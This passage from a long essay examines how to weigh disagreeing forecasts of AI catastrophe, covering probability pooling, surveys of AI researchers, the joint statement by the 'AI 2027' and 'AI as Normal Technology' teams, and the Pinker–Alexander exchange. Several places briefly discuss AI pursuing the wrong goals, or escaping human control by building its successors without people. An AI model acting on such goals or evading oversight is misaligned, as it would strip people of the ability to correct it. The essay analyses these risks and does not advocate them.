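| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

In the second row, the two methods' results differ by a factor of ten. The middle column suits a listener who thinks the pessimists may have the right model, while the last column suits one who thinks both groups are misreading the same evidence and the optimists are misreading it less.

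The 10 percent is also a judgement that needs support. Someone who studied the pessimists' arguments and gave their model a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right would arrive at 0.14 percent, close to the optimists' estimate.

### Answers outside the range

Every method so far has given a figure between the two forecasts, but when the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence, the right answer can be higher or lower than both.

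Suppose floods come to the river town in 1 percent of weeks. One resident has seen that the river is unusually high and puts the probability of a flood this week at 10 percent. Another hasn't seen the river but has heard that the dam upstream is releasing water, and also says 10 percent. Any average of their estimates is 10 percent. But each piece of news has raised the odds of a flood from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9, a factor of 11. If the two pieces of news are independent, together they raise the odds by a factor of 121, to 121 to 99, which is a probability of 55 percent.

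*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a family of rules for cases like this. A credence is a person's degree of belief. The simplest rule multiplies one person's odds by the other's. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a diagnosis (odds of 9 to 1) and hears that a colleague is 80 percent sure (4 to 1) should multiply 9 by 4, which gives odds of 36 to 1, or about 97 percent. The colleague is less confident but still makes the first person more confident, an effect the paper calls synergy.

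The rule can also produce an answer below both forecasts. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines two experts who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent. If each has independent evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, their combined estimate is 4.2 percent. That calculation assumes both started at even odds. If both had started at 1 percent and found separate evidence that raised their estimates to 15 and 20 percent, the combined estimate would be 81 percent.

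For two people with separate evidence and a shared starting point, the combined odds are the product of their odds divided by the starting odds. The AI groups' figures give very different answers depending on where they started:

| Shared starting probability | Combined probability from 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

In the last row, even the optimists' 0.12 percent is slightly above the starting point, so their evidence mildly supports catastrophe and the combined figure is higher than the pessimists'. In the first row, both groups have found evidence against catastrophe, so the combined figure is lower than the optimists'. Someone who hears only the two forecasts can't tell which row applies.

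None of the three is a good estimate for this dispute, because the two groups had mostly the same evidence by the end. The median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist 31, much of it on shared reading and discussion. Multiplying their odds would count the shared evidence twice. Dietrich and List reserve multiplication for people who share no information beyond a common background, and geometric pooling for people who have the same information. Most real disputes fall between these cases.

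Multiplication may still be useful to people who know little about a subject. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds another person's evidence to one's own, and that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts. To use it well, laypeople would need to know something about where the experts' evidence came from.

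### Probabilities close to zero

Geometric pooling gives great influence to whoever names the smallest number, so the result depends on how close to zero a forecaster can credibly go. If the optimists had said one in a million, the geometric mean of the odds would have fallen from 1.7 percent to 0.05 percent. If they had said zero, the mean would have been zero whatever the pessimists said, which is why Dietrich and List apply the method only to probabilities above zero. The arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 10 percent in both cases.

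Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the limit depends on the reliability of the forecaster's reasoning. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

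where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would still be unlikely if there were one, again 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's own estimate, and almost none of it comes from the calculation in the report. The formula is a weighted average of two probabilities, as in the bridge example, with a flawed argument in place of the second builder.

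Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that the report's chance of being wrong is higher than 1 in 1,000. One statistical analysis estimated that if all journals were scrutinized as closely as leading ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong 1 or 2 percent of the time. Even when the arithmetic is right, a risk estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in its background theory or in the model that applies the theory to the case.

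One test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physics may well support that figure if the theory is right, but nobody can be that sure that the theory, the model and the calculation are all correct. A second independent argument for safety helps much more than an even smaller probability from the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

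This applies less to the AI optimists, because their 0.12 percent is far larger than one in a billion and was an overall judgement, which should already include the chance of being wrong. A critic can still ask whether it includes enough. If an optimist had reached 0.12 percent through an argument with a 5 percent chance of being badly mistaken, and the probability of catastrophe in that case were 10 percent, the total would be about 0.6 percent. But the 5 and 10 percent figures are as much judgements as the 0.12 percent was.

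The pessimists' reasoning can be flawed too. Ord and colleagues accept that the effect is symmetric, since doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one. An estimate of 20 percent is not extreme, so doubt could move it either way. If the estimate depends on a long theoretical argument with a 50 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and the optimists' figure is right if the argument fails, the estimate falls to 10 percent. In percentage points, this correction is much larger than any made to the optimists' figure above.

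The second term of the formula is also easy to abuse. A flaw in a proof that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. If a crank says a new kind of toaster will end the world, the engineer who disagrees may have made a mistake, but the probability of disaster given that mistake is still tiny. The formula can justify taking the crank seriously only if someone makes up a large value for that probability.

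In Pascal's mugging, an extreme version of this problem, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify handing it over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that very large potential harms deserve attention at low probabilities, replies that this objection isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. That is a fair answer to the charge of exploiting tiny probabilities, but it depends on whether the claimed probabilities deserve belief, since a mugger could just as easily claim a 20 percent chance of harm as a one-in-a-trillion chance.

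Arithmetic averaging is vulnerable to exaggerated alarm because large numbers dominate it. If a third person with no argument joined the AI dispute and said 90 percent, the average of the three figures would be 37 percent. Even in a large survey, a minority of high answers can pull the mean well above the median. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI and a mean of 16.2 percent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes. Geometric pooling has the opposite weakness in a dispute over small probabilities, because it gives more influence to people who exaggerate how safe things are. The only protection against either problem is to weight each forecast by the reasons behind it before looking at the number.

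Many such numbers have little basis. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who had to answer in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. People who were asked for a "1 in X" chance instead gave a median 750,000 times lower. The format of the question produced this difference, which is thousands of times larger than the gap between the AI optimists and pessimists.

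## A middling outcome and a middling probability are different things

People can agree on the probability of a disaster and still not know what kind of future to expect. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. That probability is in the middle of the scale, but the outcome is everyone's death, not a moderate amount of harm.

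People often infer a middling outcome from a middling probability, typically by saying something like "nobody knows whether AI will be wonderful or terrible, so it will probably be a bit of both". The first half of that sentence describes what the speaker knows, and the second half predicts what will happen.

### Two peaks and one average

Suppose a forecaster gives 45 percent to a very good future, 45 percent to a catastrophe and 10 percent to something mixed. This distribution has two peaks, with a dip where the mixed future is. Score the very good future at 100, the catastrophe at −100 and the mixed future at 0. (Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be worse than a very good future would be good should use a lower number than −100.) A second forecaster, who is nearly sure of a mixed future, gets the same average:

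| | Very good | Mixed | Catastrophic | Average score | Average error from guessing "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 | 90 |
| One peak | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 | 10 |

The mixed future is also the median for both forecasters, since a better outcome is exactly as likely as a worse one. It is also the single guess with the smallest average error. In the two-peaked case, guessing "mixed" is off by 90 points on average, while guessing either extreme is off by 100. But the two-peaked forecaster gives the mixed future only a 10% chance, less than either extreme. The two forecasts have the same average and median, even though the two-peaked forecaster thinks a catastrophe is nine times as likely as the other forecaster does.

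Uncertainty is sometimes a reason to expect a mixed outcome. Someone who tosses 100 fair coins has no idea how any one of them will land, but can be about 96 percent sure of getting between 40 and 60 heads. A single toss has no middle outcome, and neither do 100 tosses if 99 of the coins somehow copy the first. So being unsure is a reason to expect a mixed outcome only when the result depends on many separate causes and no single cause settles the rest.

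In the two-peaked picture of AI, the outcome depends on a single uncertainty. The online essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes a simplified story that circulates on the forum LessWrong, in which an extremely powerful AI arrives fairly soon. If researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on the goals and values people intend, the result is close to utopia, and if they haven't, everyone dies. The essay argues that the outcome is more like the sum of many uncertainties. It predicts that weaker AIs will already have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any AI could disempower humanity. It also predicts that abilities will be uneven, so a superhuman mathematician may be unremarkable at other things, and that the future will remain a compromise between many parties, as the present is. A critic could dispute each of these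 brief reasons, but they are the right kind of reasons for expecting a mixed future, and not knowing which camp to believe isn't one.

### How AI researchers spread their probabilities

In October 2023, AI researchers as a group did not have a two-peaked forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (such as a surge in human flourishing), good overall, roughly neutral, bad overall, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

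The median was 10 percent for an extremely good outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one. A respondent who gave exactly those figures would have had 85 percent left for the three outcomes in between. This is decent evidence for people who expect a middling future, because these researchers were asked about outcomes and put most of their probability there. (The middle three cover a lot of ground, though. A future can be bad on balance without being anything a moderate would recognise as moderate.)

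Some 64 percent of respondents gave at least some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave 5 percent or more to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave 5 percent or more to an extremely good one. AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists. The Quartz writer's description of two camps, each certain of itself, doesn't fit most of the AI researchers surveyed.

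The same survey contains an example of a middling probability of something extreme. Grace and colleagues described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The question was only about this argument, so the answer doesn't show that researchers expect progress to speed up somewhat.

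These numbers warrant caution. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its extinction questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent who finished the survey was asked about such outcomes in two ways, and that four differently worded questions got similar answers. One of the four, the question with five outcomes, offers as many good futures as bad ones, so the 5 percent median can't be entirely due to a leading question.

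But wording did make a difference. One group gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and another gave a probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause it. The second probability shouldn't be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways it could happen. Yet 51 percent of the people asked about control answered 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent of the others. That small difference, which could be chance, moved the median from 5 percent to 10 because people favour round numbers. Wording had a much larger effect on dates. An occupation is made of tasks, yet the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation only by 2116.

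Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no special skill at forecasting. The answers are also three years old, and AI Impacts has since released results from a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. On policy, 35 percent of respondents in 2023 said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so this may not be a trend, but people can evidently be unsure about the outcome without being in the middle on policy.

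### A forecast with its own causes

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually. They reject both the utopian and the doomsayer visions because both treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Readers often mistake their view for a compromise between the two. Utopians and doomsayers disagree about whether such an AI would turn out well or badly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the future depends on that one question.

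Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how technology spreads, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides into four stages. Developers build more capable models, companies turn the models into products, users learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on later stages. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, so people have many chances to steer its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be true even if AI began to improve its own design, because the obstacles are outside the system.

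This is a substantive forecast, and it could be wrong. They predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 attempt to describe the world up to 2026. They write that his technical predictions proved "eerily accurate", but his predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong, as he has conceded. That supports their claim that AI's effects don't follow directly from its abilities. It also suggests that social effects are hard for anyone to predict, including people who expect them to arrive slowly.

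The view isn't especially sceptical by standards outside Silicon Valley. Narayanan and Kapoor think their expectations about jobs are at the more aggressive end of what economists expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median member of a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity.

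Many people have tried to find a position halfway between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is surprisingly hard because each is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and a mixture may contradict itself. For example, combining superintelligence in 2028 with decades of gradual adoption leaves unexplained why machines that outperform the best people at everything can't also speed up adoption. *AI 2027* holds that they can, and *AI as Normal Technology* holds that no lab will produce such machines in 2028.

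Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A reader can therefore consistently give each of the two accounts a 50 percent probability, but should then expect one of the two worlds rather than something halfway between them.

They may overstate the difficulty. By their own account, their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so someone can accept one set without the other. For example, a person can hold a coherent position between the two camps by thinking that AI will spread slowly through hospitals and law firms but will also be hard to control. Research inside AI companies could also move at a different speed from adoption outside them. Events have kept pace with some parts of *AI 2027* better than others, which suggests that parts of a scenario can come true separately. An intermediate view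 needs its own causal story, as the other two do, and many proposed compromises don't have one.

### What the two teams agreed on

In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop where the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, then drafted a joint statement, which the two teams revised. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

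Both teams say that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists (systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply). Both also say that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade, but they disagree about whether it will. They also agree that AI will soon match experts on most existing tests, that it might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, and that it will be at least as important as the internet.

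The policy agreements are more specific:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine AI systems during and after training, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the companies are doing, and should watch for rapid AI progress that happens in secret.

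Neither team had to change its forecast to sign this list. Audits are useful whether superintelligence is three years away or AI is a technology like electricity. The council in the river town could similarly pay for a gauge upstream, which both the 1 percent camp and the 20 percent camp should want. Looking for measures that both sides can support is a better way to find common policy than splitting the difference, but it mostly turns up measures whose burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent. The teams still disagreed about alignment, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor think other methods can provide much of the control over AI, while the *AI 2027* team expects those methods to fail against superhuman systems.

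A year later the forecasts were further apart. The joint statement said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three *AI 2027* authors who signed it had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They were also calling for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown.

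One of their methods was to extend the trends in an Anthropic chart that tracks how much of the company's research AI can handle at different levels of automation. Narayanan looked at such a chart and didn't think it implied that an intelligence explosion was close. He allows that AI research agents may soon overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgment. But he expects that even when AI can do every task people know how to specify, people will still have to do the work between tasks, which will limit the pace. Averaging these two readings would produce a date that neither side's reasoning supports.

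Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. In his comments on the chart, he says humans could lose control once AI builds its successors without people, and he considers that closed loop a good target for regulation. *AI 2027* warns of the same event, although the two differ greatly on how soon it might happen. Their agreement doesn't extend to a pause now, which is much easier to justify if the event is a year away than if it is decades away.

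### Whether any long-run future is ordinary

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2021 essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, that even cautious-sounding views of the future imply that we live at an extraordinary time. His argument challenges a common feeling among people who expect a mixed future that theirs is the modest view, and that anyone who predicts something stranger has to prove it. If humans or their descendants eventually settle the galaxy, their civilisation could last for billions of years, and everyone alive today would be living at its very beginning. This would be true even if expansion started in 100,000 years rather than this century, because 100,000 years is 0.01 percent of a billion.

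The remaining option is that it never happens. Something would then have to prevent it for as long as humanity has the chance, whether extinction, a permanent technical barrier or a lasting choice to stay at home. It is also bold to be confident of that. Karnofsky concludes that no view of the long-run future is ordinary enough to accept by default.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a forecast because it sounds like science fiction. But it doesn't make any particular forecast likely, or give a reason to expect the great change this century rather than in the year 3000. A strange future could also be a middling one. For example, people spread over a thousand planets might be happy on some and miserable on others.

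The best argument for expecting a mixed outcome comes from earlier technologies. Engines and electricity made people far richer, but burning fuel for them polluted the air and warmed the climate. Cars let people travel more freely, but crashes killed a great many. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that such effects are hard to foresee because they arise from how people and technology interact. Few observers expected chatbots to become companions or to feed some users' delusions. In the terms used earlier, each technology amounted to thousands of coin tosses, as different people put it to different uses and others adapted, passed laws or found remedies. If AI spreads in the same way, a mixed result is the natural forecast, and it has more precedent than either utopia or extinction.

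The record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be around to compile a record, so any record we have can only list technologies that people survived. Eighty years without a nuclear war also doesn't show that the risk was negligible. Even if the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding a war for that long would be about 45 percent.

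The other reason is that people remained in charge of fixing the problems earlier technologies caused. Both teams behind the joint statement accept that strong AGI within a decade would break this pattern, so the history of electricity can't settle what would happen then. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore limit their forecast and say only that they do not know what lies beyond it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

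## When the two sides do not have equal evidence

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen describes two diners who each work out in their heads what everyone in their group owes for a meal. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. In past disagreements, each has been right about equally often. Christensen argues that both should become less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely. If the camps in a public debate resemble these diners, a listener has good reason to split the difference between them.

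### The equal-weight view

Adam Elga named this position the equal-weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Before they did the sum, each diner thought the other equally likely to be right if they disagreed. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers.
2. Neither diner can use the disputed arithmetic to decide who made the mistake, because that would assume the answer.
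3. The fact that an answer is one's own is no reason to trust it more.
4. So each diner should still think the two answers equally likely to be right.
5. If the dispute is about a probability, each person should therefore move halfway towards the other's figure.

Elga defends the third premise with a case about horse races. Suppose two people judge a series of close races and start out thinking they are equally good at it. If one of them assumes that she is right in 70 percent of their disagreements, after a hundred disagreements she will conclude, without checking any results, that she was right about seventy times and is the better judge.

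The first premise is the hardest to satisfy in public debates. Under Elga's general rule, a person's confidence that they are right should match the chance they would have given themselves of being right in that kind of disagreement, before thinking the question through. Someone who expects a river engineer to be right in 95 percent of their disagreements about floods should move nearly all the way to the engineer's view. They should move halfway only when they disagree with a peer, someone they consider equally likely to be right.

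A person's answer can also be evidence about their reliability. In another version of Christensen's story, the second diner says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, so the first diner can reasonably dismiss the answer. Some optimists likewise dismiss forecasts of human extinction as too absurd to come from a peer. But both diners accept that a share can't exceed the total, whereas pessimists and optimists share no belief that rules out extinction. An unprecedented outcome may deserve a low probability, but predicting one isn't the same kind of error as the diner's.

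Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view leaves out the original evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines two people who study the same evidence and arrive at probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Suppose the evidence supports 20 percent. Under the equal-weight view, both people should move to 50 percent, as they should if the evidence supported 80, so the person who reasoned well gets no credit for it. Kelly thinks people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a competent person read it differently. The right answer may then be closer to 20 percent than to 50.

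Defenders of the equal-weight view can reply that it only tells people how to respond to a disagreement and doesn't excuse the original misreading. They can add that someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as someone who hasn't. Kelly's advice is therefore hard for the people who disagree to follow, but easier for a listener who belongs to neither camp and has time to read the evidence. Such a listener has little reason to only count opinions.

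### What splitting the difference requires

The diners had the same information, were equally reliable and did their sums separately. Each of these conditions matters.

If one resident of the river town has read the upstream gauge records and another hasn't, the second should mostly adopt the first's estimate, since it already draws on everything the second knows. In the AI debate, though, the camps seem to share most facts about the present. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that opposing guests rarely differed about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, agreed about the state of the technology but disagreed about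 how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from failures.

Two people can share the same facts without knowing the same arguments. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes such debates as having layers: the objections that first occur to people, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections to the risk all came from the first layer. In early 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, but it was never released. Gowers suspects that his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky. He was no less intelligent than Yudkowsky, but they were not yet peers on this question. Likewise, a pessimist who has never met the best objections is not yet a peer of an optimist who knows them.

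Reliability determines the weights. If two unbiased estimates have independent errors with variances v₁ and v₂, the most accurate weighted average gives the first estimate a weight of

v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

Two judges should get equal weight only when their errors have equal variance. If one judge's typical error is twice the other's, the more accurate judge should get 80 percent of the weight and the other 20 percent.

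Correlated errors reduce the value of additional opinions more than it might seem. If the weaker judge's errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with the better judge's, the weaker judge's weight falls from 20 percent to zero, because the second opinion adds mostly noise to what the first already contains. Similarly, ten people on one side whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other count as only about 1.8 independent judges, since the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5). A thousand such people would still count as slightly less than two. A petition with many signatures is therefore weak evidence if the signatories all read the same book, and so are the views of several sceptical columnists who all quote the same professor.

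### The evidence against pessimists

People have long made failed predictions of disaster. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return by October 1844. The biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famines and lost a bet to the economist Julian Simon. A listener might reasonably conclude that people who predict disaster are unreliable, and discount the next warning.

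How large the discount should be depends on what the warnings said. Suppose thirty warnings of disaster all fail:

| Probability that each warning stated | Chance that all thirty fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a billion |
| 25% | about 1 in 5,600 |
| 2% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

Thirty failed warnings would discredit forecasters who had put the risk at 50 or even 25 percent each time. They would barely count against a forecaster who had said 2 percent, and would favour an estimate of 0.1 percent over one of 2 percent by less than two to one. A record of failure is therefore strong evidence against people who made confident predictions, but weak evidence against people who warn of small risks. It counts against AI pessimists who say 25 percent, provided that their warning belongs in the same class as the earlier ones.

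Pessimists have some reason to say that old failed prophecies don't count against them. The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, says in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) that for most of Western history, virtually everyone believed humanity was indestructible. If Torres is right, very few of the old prophecies were forecasts of human extinction from a physical cause. Having fewer comparable forecasts weakens the charge against pessimists, but it also leaves them with no successes to point to.

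Pessimists also reply that a record without extinctions is weak evidence of safety, since only survivors can compile one. This is correct for extinction but for little else. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and could have recorded them. And if the causes of extinction were common, we would also expect survivors to have recorded many near misses that killed, say, a third of humanity.

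A third reply is that averted disasters look like false alarms. Scientists warned in the 1970s and 1980s that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, which averted the worst of the damage. But forecasters can excuse any failed prediction this way unless someone checks whether people did enough to prevent the harm. The millennium bug, which programmers feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000, is harder to judge. Companies spent heavily on repairs, but some countries that prepared much less also had few serious problems. The best way to tell prevention from a false alarm is to compare places that acted with places that didn't, which is rarely possible when a threat affects the whole planet.

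The other common complaint is that pessimists rely on long chains of argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), accuses people who fear AI of building a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic partly supports him. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes four claims about the danger: AI can go beyond human ability, superintelligent AI will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be the wrong ones, and building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is 66 percent. At 70 percent each, it is 24 percent, and at 30 percent each, it is below 1 percent.

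Optimists have chains too. Across 1,943 conclusions about AI, Koçak and colleagues found an average of 5.85 premises behind pessimistic ones and 5.47 behind optimistic ones. If every premise were independent and had a 90 percent chance of being true, that difference would lower the probability of the average argument from about 56 to 54 percent. The way the premises fit together matters more. LeCun reached his conclusion by three parallel routes, any of which might be enough, while Yampolskiy's was a single nested argument that needed all its parts. An argument with spare routes can survive a bad premise. (The models that extracted these arguments did not judge whether the premises were true, and podcast guests may argue more carefully elsewhere.)

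Safety can also be described as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If people have to solve five problems to survive superhuman AI, and have a 90 percent chance of solving each, their chance of solving all five is 59 percent. Whether a speaker describes danger or safety as the long chain depends on which outcome they treat as the default. They need a separate argument for that default, because counting premises doesn't justify it.

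### The evidence against optimists

Optimists have also made forecasting errors. Superforecasters, for example, underestimated AI progress on all four of the 2022 tournament's resolved questions about it. Someone who has repeatedly been surprised by what AI can do should probably trust their sense of its limits less.

An optimist can answer that a technology that advances faster is not necessarily deadlier, since test scores measure only capability. But many arguments for optimism relied on AI being weak. Someone who said in 2022 that AI was harmless because it couldn't do simple sums now needs a different argument.

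A personal stake in the outcome is a separate reason to doubt what someone says. Suppose 90 percent of a company's engineers would call its product safe if it were safe, and 80 percent would call it safe if it were dangerous. An engineer's statement that the product is safe then favours safety by only 1.125 to 1, while a statement that it is dangerous favours danger by 2 to 1. This is because 20 percent of the engineers would speak against their own interest if the product were dangerous, but only 10 percent would if it were safe.

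Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses evidence of this kind. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he points out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and that Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI although refusing could have cost him $2 million. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise the power of their products, or to obtain regulations that only they can meet. The science writer Philip Ball's article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry itself has imposed the story of extinction. Alexander replies that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk in 2013, when he had no job in technology, and that researchers without company ties are just as worried. This is good evidence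 that companies didn't invent the fear as marketing. It doesn't show that the fear is correct, since people who already believed AI would be enormously powerful were more likely than others to start AI companies.

Both sides also have financial backing. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says industry insiders are promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, while conceding that many well-funded groups spread the warnings. Some interests are not financial. Gowers put off reading about the risk because he feared it would force him to accept moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. A pessimist who has built a career on the danger may be just as reluctant to read good news. Motives like these are a reason to give less weight to someone's unsupported opinion, but not to an argument that a listener can check.

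### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker, who had questioned AI doom scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he objected that such debates "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy" and reward clever insults. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied in October, and Pinker answered in November with an essay that takes most of an hour to read.

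The exchange looks like an ideal case for taking a middle position. Both men are careful writers who admire each other's work, or at least did, and agree about most other things. Both accept that AI is dangerous in some ways. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) notes that both want regulation and complains that they disagree only about the nature of the machine.

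Pinker and Alexander do disagree about the nature of intelligence. Pinker argues that it isn't a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to superhuman AI. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass humans. He adds that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, rats and other animals, and that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting.

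These positions conflict less than they seem to. A system that has to run experiments can still be better than people at designing and interpreting them. And a machine's abilities can be uneven, as Pinker says, and still mostly improve together, as Alexander says. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper that rejects the idea of intelligence as one linear quantity, warns both sides against hasty inferences. It argues that even very capable systems can be expected to fail sometimes at obvious tasks, so a silly error doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that excellent results on one kind of task don't show broad ability.

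Alexander and Pinker did disagree about whether AI would keep improving, and the evidence favours Alexander. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that language models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. In a 2022 debate, Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and by Alexander's account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially". AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics. Alexander thinks progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

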